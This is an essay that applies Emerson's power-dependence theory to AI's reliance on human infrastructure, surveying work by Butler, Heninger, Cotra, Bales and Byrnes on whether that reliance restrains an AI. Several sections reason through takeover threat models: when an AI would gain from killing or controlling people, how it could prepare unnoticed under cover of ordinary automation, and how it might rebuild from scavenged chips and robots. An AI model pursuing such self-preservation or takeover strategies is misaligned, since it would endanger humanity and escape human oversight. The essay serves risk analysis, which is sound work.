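# Power-dependence theory and AI's reliance on infrastructure that people maintain

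## Emerson's theory of power and how it applies to people and AI

Power-dependence theory is a sociological account of how one party gains power over another. Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, proposed that the power of party A over party B equals B's dependence on A. A lender has power over a house builder to the extent that the builder wants the loan and would have trouble getting one elsewhere. Sociologists and organisational researchers have since used the theory to study bargaining, company mergers and car makers' dealings with their suppliers.

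The theory also applies to artificial intelligence. AI systems depend on people for chips, electricity, buildings and repairs, while people rely on AI for more and more of their work. Writers on AI disagree about whether this mutual dependence, which need not be equal, limits the power AI could gain over people. Some think an AI that needs people has to keep them alive and willing to help. Others expect the need to fade, or doubt that it would restrain an AI even while it lasted.

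### Power belongs to a relation

Emerson began by criticizing researchers who ranked the members of a community from most to least powerful and called the ranking a power structure. One person may dominate a second while deferring to a third, so saying that someone "has power" is meaningless unless we also say over whom. Power is a property of a relation between two actors, each of which can be a person or a group. The question "how powerful is AI?" is incomplete for the same reason. A companion chatbot may have a lot of power over a lonely user and none over the company that runs it.

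One actor depends on another when the other's actions help it reach its goals. Dependence rises with the actor's "motivational investment" in those goals and falls as they become available outside the relation. An alternative counts for less if it is expensive or slow. Emerson specified only these directions and left how the two factors combine to be determined by observation. He saw that they resemble demand and supply, but he preferred to speak of dependence because the term also covers a child who wants a playmate and a nation that wants a treaty respected.

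Emerson defines power as the amount of resistance in one actor that the other could overcome. Power therefore exists even when nobody uses it, and it becomes visible only when one side demands something that the other would rather not do. It also extends beyond the dealings that gave rise to it. For example, someone who depends on a friend for love and respect may follow that friend into crime.

The central claim of the theory is that the two quantities are equal. With Pab for A's power over B, and Dba for B's dependence on A, every relation has a pair of equations:

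Pab = Dba

Pba = Dab

To apply Emerson's equations to AI, we need to know what AI needs from people. Its most visible need is infrastructure, meaning the chips, data centres, electricity, networks, factories and mines that let it run and spread, and the work of maintaining them. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) lists energy and maintenance alongside softer needs, including data, evaluation, legal permission, social legitimacy and places to operate. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which models human and AI populations mathematically, adds that AI systems may need people to restore them after a shock. The model assumes that a larger human population can restore at least as much as a smaller one.

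A need of this kind makes AI dependent on people only to the extent that AI cannot meet it without them. A data centre will need electricity whoever runs the power station, so its motivational investment, in a loose sense of the term, stays the same, but the availability of electricity from sources other than people can change. If machines could mine, build, generate power and make repairs without human help, AI would need every item on the list as much as before but would not depend on people for any of the physical ones. The extreme case is self-sufficient AI, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra defines as AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to survive and multiply if every human died.

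### Equal power does not cancel out

Emerson argued that when two parties have equal power over each other, their power does not cancel out. He compared two casual friends with Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, accomplices in a notorious 1924 murder case. Both relations may be balanced, but the friends can disregard each other, while Leopold and Loeb each had a profound hold on the other. He suggested that one might even describe both parties in a relation like theirs as controlled by the relation itself.

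The sociologist Peter Blau disagreed, holding that mutual influence of equal strength indicates a lack of power. In 1978 the political scientist David Baldwin answered in *Power and Social Exchange* with the case of nuclear deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union each restrained the other, and it would be odd to call that an absence of power. Two countries that deter each other are in a very different position from two that have nothing to do with each other, and a definition of power should distinguish between them.

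In Emerson's theory, AI's power over people equals people's dependence on AI. AI's dependence on people does not reduce that power, but it gives people a power of their own to counter it. Whether people can use their power is a separate question.

Emerson drew two measures from the pair of equations. The power advantage is A's power over B minus B's power over A. Cohesion is the average of the two dependencies, and it measures how tightly the relation binds both sides. In an invented example, AI's dependence on people starts at 9 and people's dependence on AI starts at 3. Some years later, AI can get most of what it needs without people, so its dependence has fallen to 2, while people have come to depend heavily on AI, and their dependence has risen to 8.

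| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI's dependence on people (people's power over AI) | 9 | 2 |
| People's dependence on AI (AI's power over people) | 3 | 8 |
| Power advantage | people, by 6 | AI, by 6 |
| Cohesion | 6 | 5 |

The advantage has shifted completely from people to AI, while cohesion has fallen by one point. An observer who asked only whether people and AI "need each other" would notice almost no change. A break would still be harmful overall, but most of the harm would now fall on people, whereas at the start it would have fallen on AI.

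Comparing these numbers assumes that both dependencies can be measured on one scale, which Baldwin gave good reason to doubt. If A can get B to play the piano and B can get A to rake the yard, it is hard to say which has more power. Money lets people compare unlike things in trade, but most of social life has no equivalent. It is just as hard to compare a hospital's need for diagnoses with a model's need for cooling water. The 9 and the 3 are therefore useful for showing how the definitions work and for little else. Emerson used made-up figures for the same purpose, giving the members of an imaginary group values from 1 to 5.

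### Imbalance and mutual dependence have different effects

For decades, most research on organisations studied power imbalance and neglected cohesion, or mutual dependence. Resource dependence theory, which explains what companies do by their need for one another's resources, had combined the two into a single notion of interdependence. *Power imbalance, mutual dependence, and constraint absorption* (Casciaro and Piskorski, 2005) separated them again and examined mergers and acquisitions between industries among American public companies from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence was a key driver of mergers and power imbalance was an obstacle to them, so a study that measured only interdependence would have mixed two opposite effects.

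Imbalance stands in the way because the weaker company has every reason to absorb a partner that puts pressure on it, but the stronger partner has little reason to agree. Gulati and Sytch (2007), who summarise the argument, add that the weaker company copes better with this resistance when the two depend on each other heavily. They also stress that the quantities can rise together. In the invented example, if AI's dependence on people stayed at 9 while people's dependence on AI rose from 3 to 8, people's advantage would shrink from 6 to 1 and cohesion would rise from 6 to 8.5.

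Gulati and Sytch then studied how two large American car makers dealt with their suppliers. A car maker got more out of the relationship when it and the supplier depended heavily on each other, partly because the two acted jointly and exchanged better information. It did worse when it held the advantage over a supplier, although the researchers had expected it to do better. *Power Processes in Bargaining*, a theoretical article drawing on research into dependence and deterrence, similarly proposes that more total power in a relationship brings more conciliatory tactics, while unequal power brings more hostile ones.

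With the invented numbers, these propositions favour a relation of 6 and 6 over one of 9 and 3. Both have a cohesion of 6, but only the unequal one gives a party much to gain from pressure. The later stage, at 2 and 8, is no reason for reassurance, because the imbalance is as large as at 9 and 3, but in the other direction. How far this applies to AI is uncertain. The companies in these studies worked under a common legal system, and all of them needed human labour. Casciaro and Piskorski measured mergers, which have no clear counterpart between people and AI.

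### Four ways to shrink a power advantage

Emerson thought that unbalanced relations are unstable because the stronger party tends to use its advantage and the weaker one finds compliance painful. This strain leads to changes, some of which only ease the pain. In what Emerson called cost reduction, the weaker party revises its values until the demands no longer hurt, but it remains just as exposed to future demands. For example, office workers who stop minding that software sets their hours still depend on the software as much as before.

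A balancing operation, by contrast, changes how much one party depends on the other. Each party's dependence has two factors, so the theory has exactly four such operations: the weaker side can want less or find other sources, and the stronger side can come to want more or lose its other sources.

Emerson illustrated his theory with children at play. A and B are each other's only playmates and equally keen on playing, so they take turns and treat each other as equals. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighbourhood and gets to know A but not B. A now has someone else to play with and depends less on B. Even if none of the children understands what has happened, B hears "no" from A more often and starts saying "yes" to whatever A proposes, and A gradually comes to dominate.

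B's saddest remedy is to lose interest in playing. Emerson expected this withdrawal when circumstances block the other three remedies. For people at a disadvantage to AI, wanting less would work, but it would mean giving up some of what AI provides. For instance, a town that dislikes the terms on which it gets fast planning decisions could go back to slower ones.

B can also make friends with C, or with children further down the street, so that A is still a good playmate but no longer the only one. Emerson noted that borrowers who face a single lender are similarly ready to welcome a new one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes what this remedy would look like for people. An organisation may have the legal authority and the physical means to switch an AI system off, yet be unable to do so in practice because it has no workable alternative. Independent fallback systems, retained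 human expertise and rehearsed changeover procedures all make switching the system off less disruptive.

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) applies Emerson's theory to assistants that remember their users' commitments, preferences and routines. Users who cannot take that record to another provider stay because they would lose it by leaving. A portable record would make them less dependent on their current provider, but switching to another AI assistant would leave them just as dependent on AI.

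A third remedy is to make the stronger side want more. Emerson's example is status in organised groups. The members a group values most tend to be welcome in other groups too, so they are the most likely to leave, and the group gives them status to keep them. Prestige is easy to give, many people value it, and those who come to value it gain a reason to stay. The counterpart for AI would be wanting something that only people can provide. An AI that sought people's considered approval would depend on people for it, since no machine could supply a substitute. Alignment, the degree to which an AI's goals include people's interests, only partly overlaps with this kind of dependence, because an AI might care a great deal about people's welfare without needing anything from them.

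Lastly, the weaker parties can form a coalition. If B and C become friends, each only gains an alternative to A. If they act as one, so that A must deal with both or neither, they have formed a coalition and A loses its alternative. Emerson read Marx's call to the workers of the world as a call to form such a coalition. Against AI, the coalition would consist of those who supply chips, electricity and repairs, and it would have to hold together firmly enough that an AI refused by one supplier could not turn to another. It would also have to deny AI the robots and automated factories that could replace the suppliers.

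The weaker side can use any of the four operations, and in the invented example AI starts as the weaker side. Its dependence on people fell from 9 to 2 because it found other sources. People's dependence on it rose from 3 to 8 because they came to want more of what it offers. Each change is a balancing operation, but together they moved the relation past balance and made people the weaker side. The definitions don't require such changes to stop when the two sides are equally dependent. As with the children, no party has to intend the result. A company that automates the upkeep of its data centres to save money reduces AI's dependence on people, whether or not any AI system influenced the decision.

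### Power over and power to

In Emerson's equations "power" always means power over somebody. Much of the writing on dangerous AI uses the word for something else, and the philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, shows how much trouble the ambiguity can cause. Power to is the ability to achieve one's own goals, whether or not anyone else has to give way. A researcher who cures a cancer gains wealth, and with it power to do many things, and the patients gain as well. Power over is different, at least when it is illegitimate: if one party dominates, some other party is dominated. (A basketball coach who runs the team's training with the players' consent and for their good has power over them without disempowering them.)

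A well-known argument holds that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power, because money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. Bales points out that this argument is about "power to", the ability to achieve goals. The conclusion that people would lose power requires a further step, and he identifies two possibilities. AI might use its abilities to gain power over people, either to direct their labour or to prevent them from interfering. Or it might take resources that people need, disempowering them as a side effect.

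An AI seeks power over people because it wants something from them or fears something they might do. Bales calls the range of abilities in which this makes sense a Goldilocks zone, where the AI is strong enough to overpower people but still weak enough to benefit from their work or worry about their resistance. He is unsure that the zone exists, since a system able to dominate people might have little use for them, though he allows that an AI could be strong in some respects and weak in others. Even inside the zone, trade may be a better way than force to get people's labour, because war uses up the winner's resources too.

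The side-effect story does not require such a zone. An AI that took land and energy for its own projects would not have to make anyone do anything, and it might take them whether people were useful, threatening or neither. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes a milder version, in which an AI outbids people for land, energy and materials. This lowers people's disagreement point, which is how well off they are if bargaining fails. People who had never relied on AI's services could lose as much in this way as anyone else.

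One can stretch Emerson's definition to cover this case by saying that people depend on the AI to leave their land alone. Emerson thought his notion of dependence was broad enough to cover most forms of power, and Baldwin shows that even "your money or your life" can be described as an exchange in which the robber supplies the victim's survival. The equation still holds under this reading, but a supplier and a robber differ in practice. People can reduce their dependence on a supplier by wanting less or shopping elsewhere, but neither helps much against someone who can take what they have.

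### Two limits of the translation

Neither "people" nor "AI" is a single actor. Emerson counted a group as an actor only if its members dealt with outsiders as a unit, which chip makers, electricity companies, governments, technicians and ordinary users rarely do. AI's dependence on people as a whole could be 9 while its dependence on any one supplier was 1, because another could take that supplier's place. Each supplier would then have very little power over AI, and the 9 would describe only the power they could have by acting together.

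AI is not a single party either. Bales notes that it is unclear how to count AI systems, since many copies of one model might be many systems or one system running many times. Companies also own and operate these systems. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) limits its argument to current and foreseeable systems. It treats them as lacking real independence and unable to resist their provider, which can rebuild a companion while the user's conversation with it continues. Where that description holds, a user's dependence on a chatbot gives power mainly to the company behind it. "AI's power over people" is then partly the power of some people over others. The power belongs to AI systems only to the extent that they act independently of their owners.

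The other limit is that Emerson's dependence requires goals, and one may doubt that a machine has any. Some philosophers hold that nothing can be goal-driven unless it "gives a damn", which they think requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales thinks this objection should carry some weight but doubts that it is decisive, since a system might pursue goals in a thinner sense that is enough to cause concern. The thinner sense is enough for Emerson's theory too, because he never tied dependence to a conscious wish. He counted as goals both the satisfactions that people consciously seek and the rewards that they get from a relation without being aware of them. For the theory to apply, an AI need only behave as if it had goals, by picking actions because they lead to some result and changing course when someone threatens to withhold what the result requires.

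Power in Emerson's sense requires the dependent party to respond in some way to the prospect of losing what it depends on. A lamp needs electricity, but nobody has power over it in this sense, because it offers no resistance that a threat could overcome. An AI that was indifferent to being switched off would be like the lamp in this one respect. People who controlled its electricity could stop it, but they could not use the prospect of a power cut to change its behavior beforehand.

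## The view that AI's need for people restrains it

### Butler's kindly machines

The idea that machines would look after people because they need them is older than the computer. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. Samuel Butler, an Englishman who later became known as a novelist, had signed it "Cellarius". Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing far faster than plants or animals had, and predicted that they would one day replace people as the dominant species.

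Butler thought people might do quite well out of it. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and "it is reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly", because machines would depend on people to exist. People would fuel and repair the machines, recycle worn-out ones and, above all, build new ones. Butler asked his readers to imagine that all the animals in Great Britain had died and that the country had no contact with the rest of the world. A terrible number of people would die, he argued, and machines in a world without people would be at least as badly off.

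Butler's comparison with farm animals supports less than he took from it. Farmers depend on their herds, but they can spare any particular cow, and they decide how each one lives and when it dies. Butler pointed out that machines cannot eat people, and added, perhaps as a joke, that meat-eating had done animals far more good than harm. A better answer is that people can refuse to maintain the machines. Sheep cannot threaten to withhold their wool, so they gain no bargaining power from the farmer's dependence on them.

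Butler doubted that people would remain able to refuse to tend machines. He wrote that people and machines depended on each other for countless benefits, and that people were becoming more subservient by the day, with more and more of them "bound down as slaves" to tend machines. This same work was supposed to make the machines treat people kindly. In Emerson's terms, feeding an engine should give the stoker power over it, but the work becomes servitude once people need the engine so badly that the stoker cannot stop.

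The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler argued that if people found this impossible, it would prove that their servitude had already begun and that they had accepted it. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, but it is a reasonable test of people's dependence on the machines, and the result would be the same however kindly the machines treated them.

### Why an AI that killed everyone might doom itself

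The modern version of the argument comes from *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a May 2023 essay by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. "TAI" means transformative AI, a system powerful enough to remake society. The essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who had suggested in 2022 that losing to a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within a second. Heninger objects that one side can lose a conflict without the other side winning. If everyone died tomorrow, no one would remain to keep the AI running.

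On this view, AI depends on people for its electricity and chips. Data centres draw power from a grid, people run the power stations, and someone has to manufacture replacements for the many parts that break. The chips also wear out, and Heninger says the processors that run AI last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Its steps take place in different parts of the world, and only a few organisations can perform each one. Much of the know-how is unwritten. Engineers acquire it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy. An AI with goals for the distant future would therefore have a strong reason to keep these people alive, because killing them would destroy the system that sustains it.

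Some of these needs are more urgent than others. A grid without operators would probably fail long before the chips wore out, so an AI that had found another source of power would have some years to learn how to make chips. It might also need far fewer chips than the world uses today, since its human customers would be gone and it could strip idle machines for parts. The argument is stronger when it rests on unwritten knowledge, because an AI can stockpile electrical transformers but not skills that nobody has written down.

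Heninger calls killing everyone suicide for the AI, but in the essay's title says only that the AI "might" doom itself. AI Impacts (2023), in its newsletter for April to June, summarised the point more cautiously, saying that AI systems relied too much on human-supported infrastructure to cause human extinction *easily* without putting themselves at risk. This version is the easiest to defend, and it allows for the possibility that an AI would take the risk.

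### Objections and replies

Heninger grants that a sufficiently capable AI might work out how to do everything itself, but says it could not be confident of this without trying, and that killing everyone first would mean risking its whole future on untested skills. Better robots would reduce the risk without removing it, since most people have good hands and still find skilled trades hard to learn.

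The strength of this reply depends on how safe the AI would be if it waited. If an AI gives itself a 70% chance of surviving alone, killing everyone is a bad gamble if it is sure to survive among people, but a sensible one if it sees an even chance that people will shut it down first. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* describes another danger of waiting: people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might threaten the first. Heninger shows that killing everyone would be risky for an AI, but the AI would have to weigh that risk against the risk of leaving people alone.

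The AI could also practise first. Heninger replies that people could detect this much more easily than deception. It may be very hard to tell whether a superintelligent system is lying about its goals, but anyone can see whether it is making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly claims that people would see ordinary robotic infrastructure being built and attack it before the AI could complete it.

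This reply assumes that the practice would look suspicious, but it may well look like ordinary business. Companies are openly automating factories and power systems because doing so saves money. An AI that a chip maker puts in charge of a production line gets its practice with the owner's approval. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing a podcast interview about superintelligence, describes frontier robots that weld and build under the control of AI in a data centre, perhaps after a stage in which AI coaches unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. The pressure to build such an economy would be enormous, since whoever did so first would gain unprecedented economic and military advantages. *We're the best servants anyone could dream of*, a satirical opinion article in Live Science, imagines what a superintelligence would order people to build for it, including advanced chips and memory,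 and points out that people are already building it.

In such a world, observers who could see the factory would still need to know whether the AI running it intends to serve its owners or outlive them, and the factory might look the same from outside in either case. Heninger considers this question about hidden goals much harder to answer. Visibility would help if governments had decided in advance how much automation was too much and were willing to halt a profitable project that exceeded the limit. Even *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* allows for an exception where every household already owns a robot, because the AI would then not have to build a robotic workforce while hostile people watched.

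Part of the reply still holds, because companies automate the steps where doing so is profitable and leave the others to people. An AI could therefore have wide experience of chip-making without ever having run the whole chain alone. Companies would have little reason to pay for a complete rehearsal, from the mine to the working data centre without people, unless that had become the cheapest way to produce. Open automation also lets outsiders count the jobs that still need a person, which they could not do if the practice were secret.

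The AI could instead try to keep the skilled workers and control them, by force or perfect persuasion, until it had learned what they know. Heninger thinks this would be significantly harder than winning over a small, hand-picked group, because the AI would need all the relevant people to cooperate, and they live across the world and may not share an ideology. The plan is consistent with Heninger's main claim, since it keeps the skilled workers alive for as long as the AI needs them, but it also shows that the claim offers them little comfort.

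Finally, the AI might not care whether it survives. Heninger answers that the scenario of a deadly power struggle already assumes an AI with long-term goals, and such an AI must survive to keep pursuing them. An AI without long-term goals would lack this reason to protect itself, but it would also have less reason to gather resources and remove everyone in its way. Heninger does not consider this a complete answer, because some people kill others and then themselves, and an AI might do the same.

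Needing people might also fail to restrain an AI if its long-term goal, such as a world without people, doesn't require its own survival. An AI could expect a successor to finish its work, although the successor would need electricity and chips too. And the need restrains an AI only if the AI recognizes it. An AI could be strong enough to wreck the economy by mistake, but not far-sighted enough to notice that its own repairs depend on the economy.

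### What an AI would do about the problem

One reader commented beneath the AI Impacts essay that a power-seeking AI would obviously need people for more than zero days, but that the essay didn't help answer the interesting question of how many more. The reader's complaint was that Heninger had not imagined being the AI and trying to solve the problem. Anyone who did would find partial solutions that the essay overlooks. The reader suggested starting with the influence that people might realistically give an AI within a decade or two, such as that of the chief financial officer of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what someone in that position could do to help an AI keep running without people. A finance chief could, for instance, order spare parts years ahead or approve solar panels and batteries beside a data centre without alarming anyone.

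The criticism is fair. Yudkowsky's scenario involves an AI clever enough to kill everyone at once without warning. An AI that capable could presumably recognize its dependence on electricity, and it would not attack while it still relied on human engineers unless it judged waiting to be worse. Heninger's argument therefore gives the AI a reason to delay and prepare, but not a reason never to attack. The length of the delay depends on how much preparation is possible while people still run everything, and a list of today's dependencies is not enough to determine that.

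The essay does count against one version of the scenario, in which an AI emerges suddenly in an economy like that of 2023 and kills everyone within days. Such an AI would have no time to stockpile supplies or learn the trades. People who fear this version need to explain how the AI would keep its electricity on afterwards, or why it would not mind losing it.

### Three conclusions that need separate arguments

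Writers who find AI's dependence on people reassuring may be making any of three claims: that AI would not kill everyone, that it would not seize control, or that it would treat people well. Heninger argues for the first. Butler argued for the third, even though he predicted that machines would rule.

Even the claim about survival gives an AI a reason only to avoid killing all of humanity. It doesn't directly protect people whose work contributes nothing to AI infrastructure. An AI in the position Heninger describes needs engineers and technicians, along with the farmers, doctors and teachers who support them and train their replacements. That may be a great many people, but it is unlikely to be everyone.

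Dependence on people can also give an AI a motive to seek control. A country that relies on foreign oil has a motive to take over the oilfields, and an AI that relies on a handful of chip factories has a similar motive to take over the factories. Bales likewise counted the need for people's labour among an AI's possible motives for seeking power over them. Heninger's doubts about enslaving the skilled workers are reasons to think a seizure of control might fail, but they don't show that an AI would not want control.

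Dependence alone does not ensure good treatment. An AI that needs people to work must keep them fit to work, and it may find that willing workers do a better job than frightened ones. But it need not give them a say in anything or care for those who cannot work. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* opens with Butler's sentence about kindness and tests the idea with a model. The AI systems in the model copy themselves and compete, and behaviour that helps them multiply becomes more common without the systems reasoning about what people are worth to them.

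The model supports Butler on human survival but largely does not support him on kind treatment. When AI systems cannot recover from breakdowns without human help, they cannot drive the number of people to zero. Fewer people means fewer repairs, so the AI population shrinks after each shock, and the harm it does to people shrinks with it. But a line of AI systems that helps people must supply all the resources for that help itself, while its rivals share the benefit of a larger and more capable human population. Without something to offset this, selection favours the rivals. AI's dependence on repairs lets people reward help, but helping gives a line an advantage only if people direct their repairs accurately enough towards the systems that have helped them.

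Any such restraint lasts only as long as the dependence does. Heninger's premise is about the AI systems of 2023. Butler also set a limit, writing that machines would depend entirely on people until they developed reproductive organs of their own. He thought that day very remote, but he noticed that machines were already helping to make other machines, and he expected people to bring the change about because it was in their interest.

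## The view that the restraint ends when AI can sustain itself

### A population that could outlive people

The idea of self-sufficient AI makes Butler's limit more exact. In *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) asks whether AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if humans suddenly went extinct. The systems would have to rely on the physical equipment already in place: the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots able to build and maintain that industry. "Indefinitely" means until growth reaches hard physical limits, such as the number of AI systems the Earth could support.

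AI would first have to keep itself running. Robots would have to maintain the power stations and data centers, repairing what broke and eventually replacing what wore out.

The next step would be to multiply. At first this might not take more hardware, because smaller or more efficient versions of the AI would let more copies run on the same machines. Once those gains ran out, its robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. Cotra lists chip-making as a requirement for growth, but chips wear out, so even a population that stayed the same size would need it.

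Over a longer period, the AI would run short of particular materials and sources of energy and have to find others. It might also have to cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, or protect its equipment against solar storms. All this would take new science. Cotra imagines that the AI might eventually run inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. That last stage is speculative, but the argument barely relies on it, because an AI that could keep repairing and rebuilding its equipment for a century would already have outlasted humanity.

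### Why deployment counts

The same AI could be self-sufficient in one economy but not in another, depending on whether it already runs the infrastructure it needs. Suppose AI systems became able to do every job in the electricity industry, but people still built and maintained the plants. If everyone then died, the AI systems would have to build and deploy robots before the grid failed, which they might or might not manage to do.

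Cotra regards this as a strength of her definition. It also fits Emerson's theory, because a robot that nobody has built cannot yet be an alternative source of repairs.

She expects companies to deploy AI soon after it becomes capable of the work. AI companies are already automating as much of their own research as they can, and she guesses that chip designers are doing the same. Once AI can handle every step of its own production, she thinks companies along the supply chain will race to automate because it makes them faster and cheaper. If a supplier is slow to automate, an AI company can try to take over that step itself. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the industry by more than a couple of years, partly because earlier AI systems would already be at work throughout the chain.

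In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss with their interviewer, Clara Collier, whether the profit motive for automation extends to every link in the supply chain. The motive is clearest in chip factories. AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and a factory that needed fewer rare specialists would be easier to build elsewhere. Collier pointed out that chip-making also relies on thousands of products further up the chain, where the reward for automating any one job is much smaller.

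Cotra's answer is general-purpose robots. Training on a very broad range of text produced systems that could code, converse and write essays at around the same time, so nobody built a separate system for each. She expects physical work to be automated in the same way. If so, companies would not need a special reason to automate each obscure job, since a robot they could buy for other purposes would do it.

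This answer works only where a robot costs less than a person. Lee thinks it will often be cheaper to use a specialised machine for 95% to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest. Companies could then automate nearly everything and still leave AI unable to sustain itself without people. Lee therefore gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within twenty years, while Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten.

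### What the milestone means for the risk

Cotra accepts Heninger's argument that an AI which killed everyone too early would doom itself, but her definition adds a point after which the argument no longer applies. After that point, an AI might still have reasons to keep people alive, perhaps because it cared about them, but it would no longer need people for its own survival.

Cotra, however, warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place. She thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical work. They might also become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing the people who build what they need.

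It may also be hard to tell when AI has reached the milestone. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and people still do a few tasks. Nobody will be sure how replaceable those last people are. An AI might be unsure too, in which case Heninger's argument would still give it some reason for restraint for a while after it had stopped needing people. This protection is weak because it relies on the AI knowing no more about its own supply chain than we do.

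Cotra finds the idea useful well before AI can sustain itself. If a misaligned AI tried to take over with today's technology, it would need to become less dependent on people. We can ask how it would do that and watch for the first steps.

### From barely managing to not needing people

Self-sufficiency is a yes-or-no matter, while dependence in Emerson's theory comes in degrees. In another 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra later offered a measure closer to a scale, which is how much an industry's output would fall if nobody could work in it.

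Farming has always depended on people so completely that removing them would cut output by 100%. Modern farms have far better machines than medieval ones, but those machines would still produce nothing without people. Cotra calls the first point at which the loss drops below 100% "adequacy", when machines can produce something on their own, however slowly. At "parity", removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a computer wins more games for the same money without a human partner.

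The share of work that machines do is a bad measure of how much AI depends on people. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without farmers' machines, but there would still be no harvest at all without the farmers. In the same way, AI could depend completely on people who did only a small part of the work.

Cotra applies the scale to AI production, by which she means chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. Adequacy here is close to self-sufficiency, though the two can differ. Suppose robots alone could make 10,000 chips a year and each chip lasted six years. The stock would settle at about 60,000 chips, whatever its starting size. If 60,000 chips were enough to run the mines, factories and power plants needed to make them, the AI could survive. If they were too few, output would fall, the stock would shrink further, and the whole system would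 eventually stop working. To meet Cotra's definition, the AI would also have to increase production.

Production supremacy is a much higher milestone. People could no longer contribute anything to making or running AI, and employing them would waste resources. Cotra thinks that reaching this point would require AI to have such varied physical skills that people would also be useless for any other physical task whose result can be checked, such as mining ore or sending something into space. Every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

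Between the two milestones, AI would still depend on people, but less than before. Industry could run without people, but it would be slower and more expensive than industry that employed them. Killing everyone would no longer be fatal to the AI, but it might set the AI back by years or decades. A patient AI with no rivals might accept the delay. An AI competing with another would have more to lose, so people's labour could still give it a reason for restraint.

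People might not notice when AI first reached adequacy, the point at which it could keep AI production going without them. Cotra observes that no company would hand AI research over to machines that could only just do it. The first machines to reach adequacy in AI production would likewise probably be working beside people who did the job far better.

### How small the start could be

Cotra pictures self-sufficient AI as having swarms of robots and a heavily automated industry. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that resembles the human brain, thinks AI could manage with far less. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects that almost as soon as AI has human-like general abilities, it could wipe people out and rebuild after very little preparation.

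Byrnes has an unusual view of what such an AI would need. He guesses that it could run at human speed on something like one consumer gaming chip, so existing chips could support hundreds of millions of copies. He also expects it to learn new physical tasks as people do. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control in a few hours, without a research project. He expects this kind of AI to come from a different method rather than from today's language models, and he thinks researchers will probably discover that method in 5 to 25 years.

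In the discussion of his essay, the claim became a thought experiment in which everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving a single AI as capable as a brilliant human scientist. It runs on one chip, draws power from a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. The robots search nearby houses for chips and panels, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from salvaged parts to join the search. The robots could get many more chips by breaking into large data centres.

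The AI would eventually have to make its own chips, but it could take its time. Solar panels last about 30 years, and chips might last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. It could also use simpler methods than people do. Chip makers print circuits with extremely complicated machines because their speed makes them cheap to run at scale. An AI with no customers could fill enormous warehouses with machines that draw circuits with electron beams, which are slower but much easier to build.

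A small starting number of robots may not matter much if they can double quickly. Two robots need 19 doublings to become about a million. At one doubling a month, that takes 19 months, and hardly anything would wear out in that time. At one doubling a year, it takes 19 years, which is still within the life of a solar panel. But if chips last only five to seven years, as Heninger says, an AI growing at the slower rate would have little more than a hundred robots when its first chips began to fail. It would then depend on finding chips that had lasted better in storage.

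### Slow supply lines and visible factories

One critic in the discussion replied that robots and solar panels depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months of its collapse, and that the power grid would fail sooner. The point about the grid doesn't apply to the thought experiment, which relies on solar panels for this reason. The critic also conceded that an AI with its own power supply could rebuild, though painfully and slowly.

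The grid matters much more if Byrnes is wrong about chips. A household's solar panels can power one gaming chip, but not a large data centre. If controlling a few robots took thousands of chips, the AI might never find enough working chips and electricity to get started. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that even a new method would probably work first at a very large scale. He expects someone to automate much of AI research on a big cluster of chips more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The first AI systems able to attempt a takeover might then be the ones that most needed the grid. This objection is not decisive, because after a catastrophe the AI would only have to run, which takes far less computing than training.

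The robots are a further difficulty. As Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, robots are physical objects and can't be copied at once like software. A robot made from old car parts would probably be clumsier than the one that built it, and the next might be clumsier still. The number of robots would grow only if the average robot helped to build more than one working successor before it broke down. The thought experiment assumes that it would, and a good human engineer with plenty of scrap might well manage it. But the thought experiment doesn't specify how often the robots would fail or how long they would take to build another, and the conclusion depends on both.

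The small start weakens Heninger's claim that killing everyone would be suicide, but starting small still looks like a bad bet for an AI that could safely wait, because working factories would be much more useful to it than scrap. Byrnes's fears don't depend on the small start. He mentions another route, in which AI first manoeuvres itself into power and the world then spends a few decades building chips and robots before people die out.

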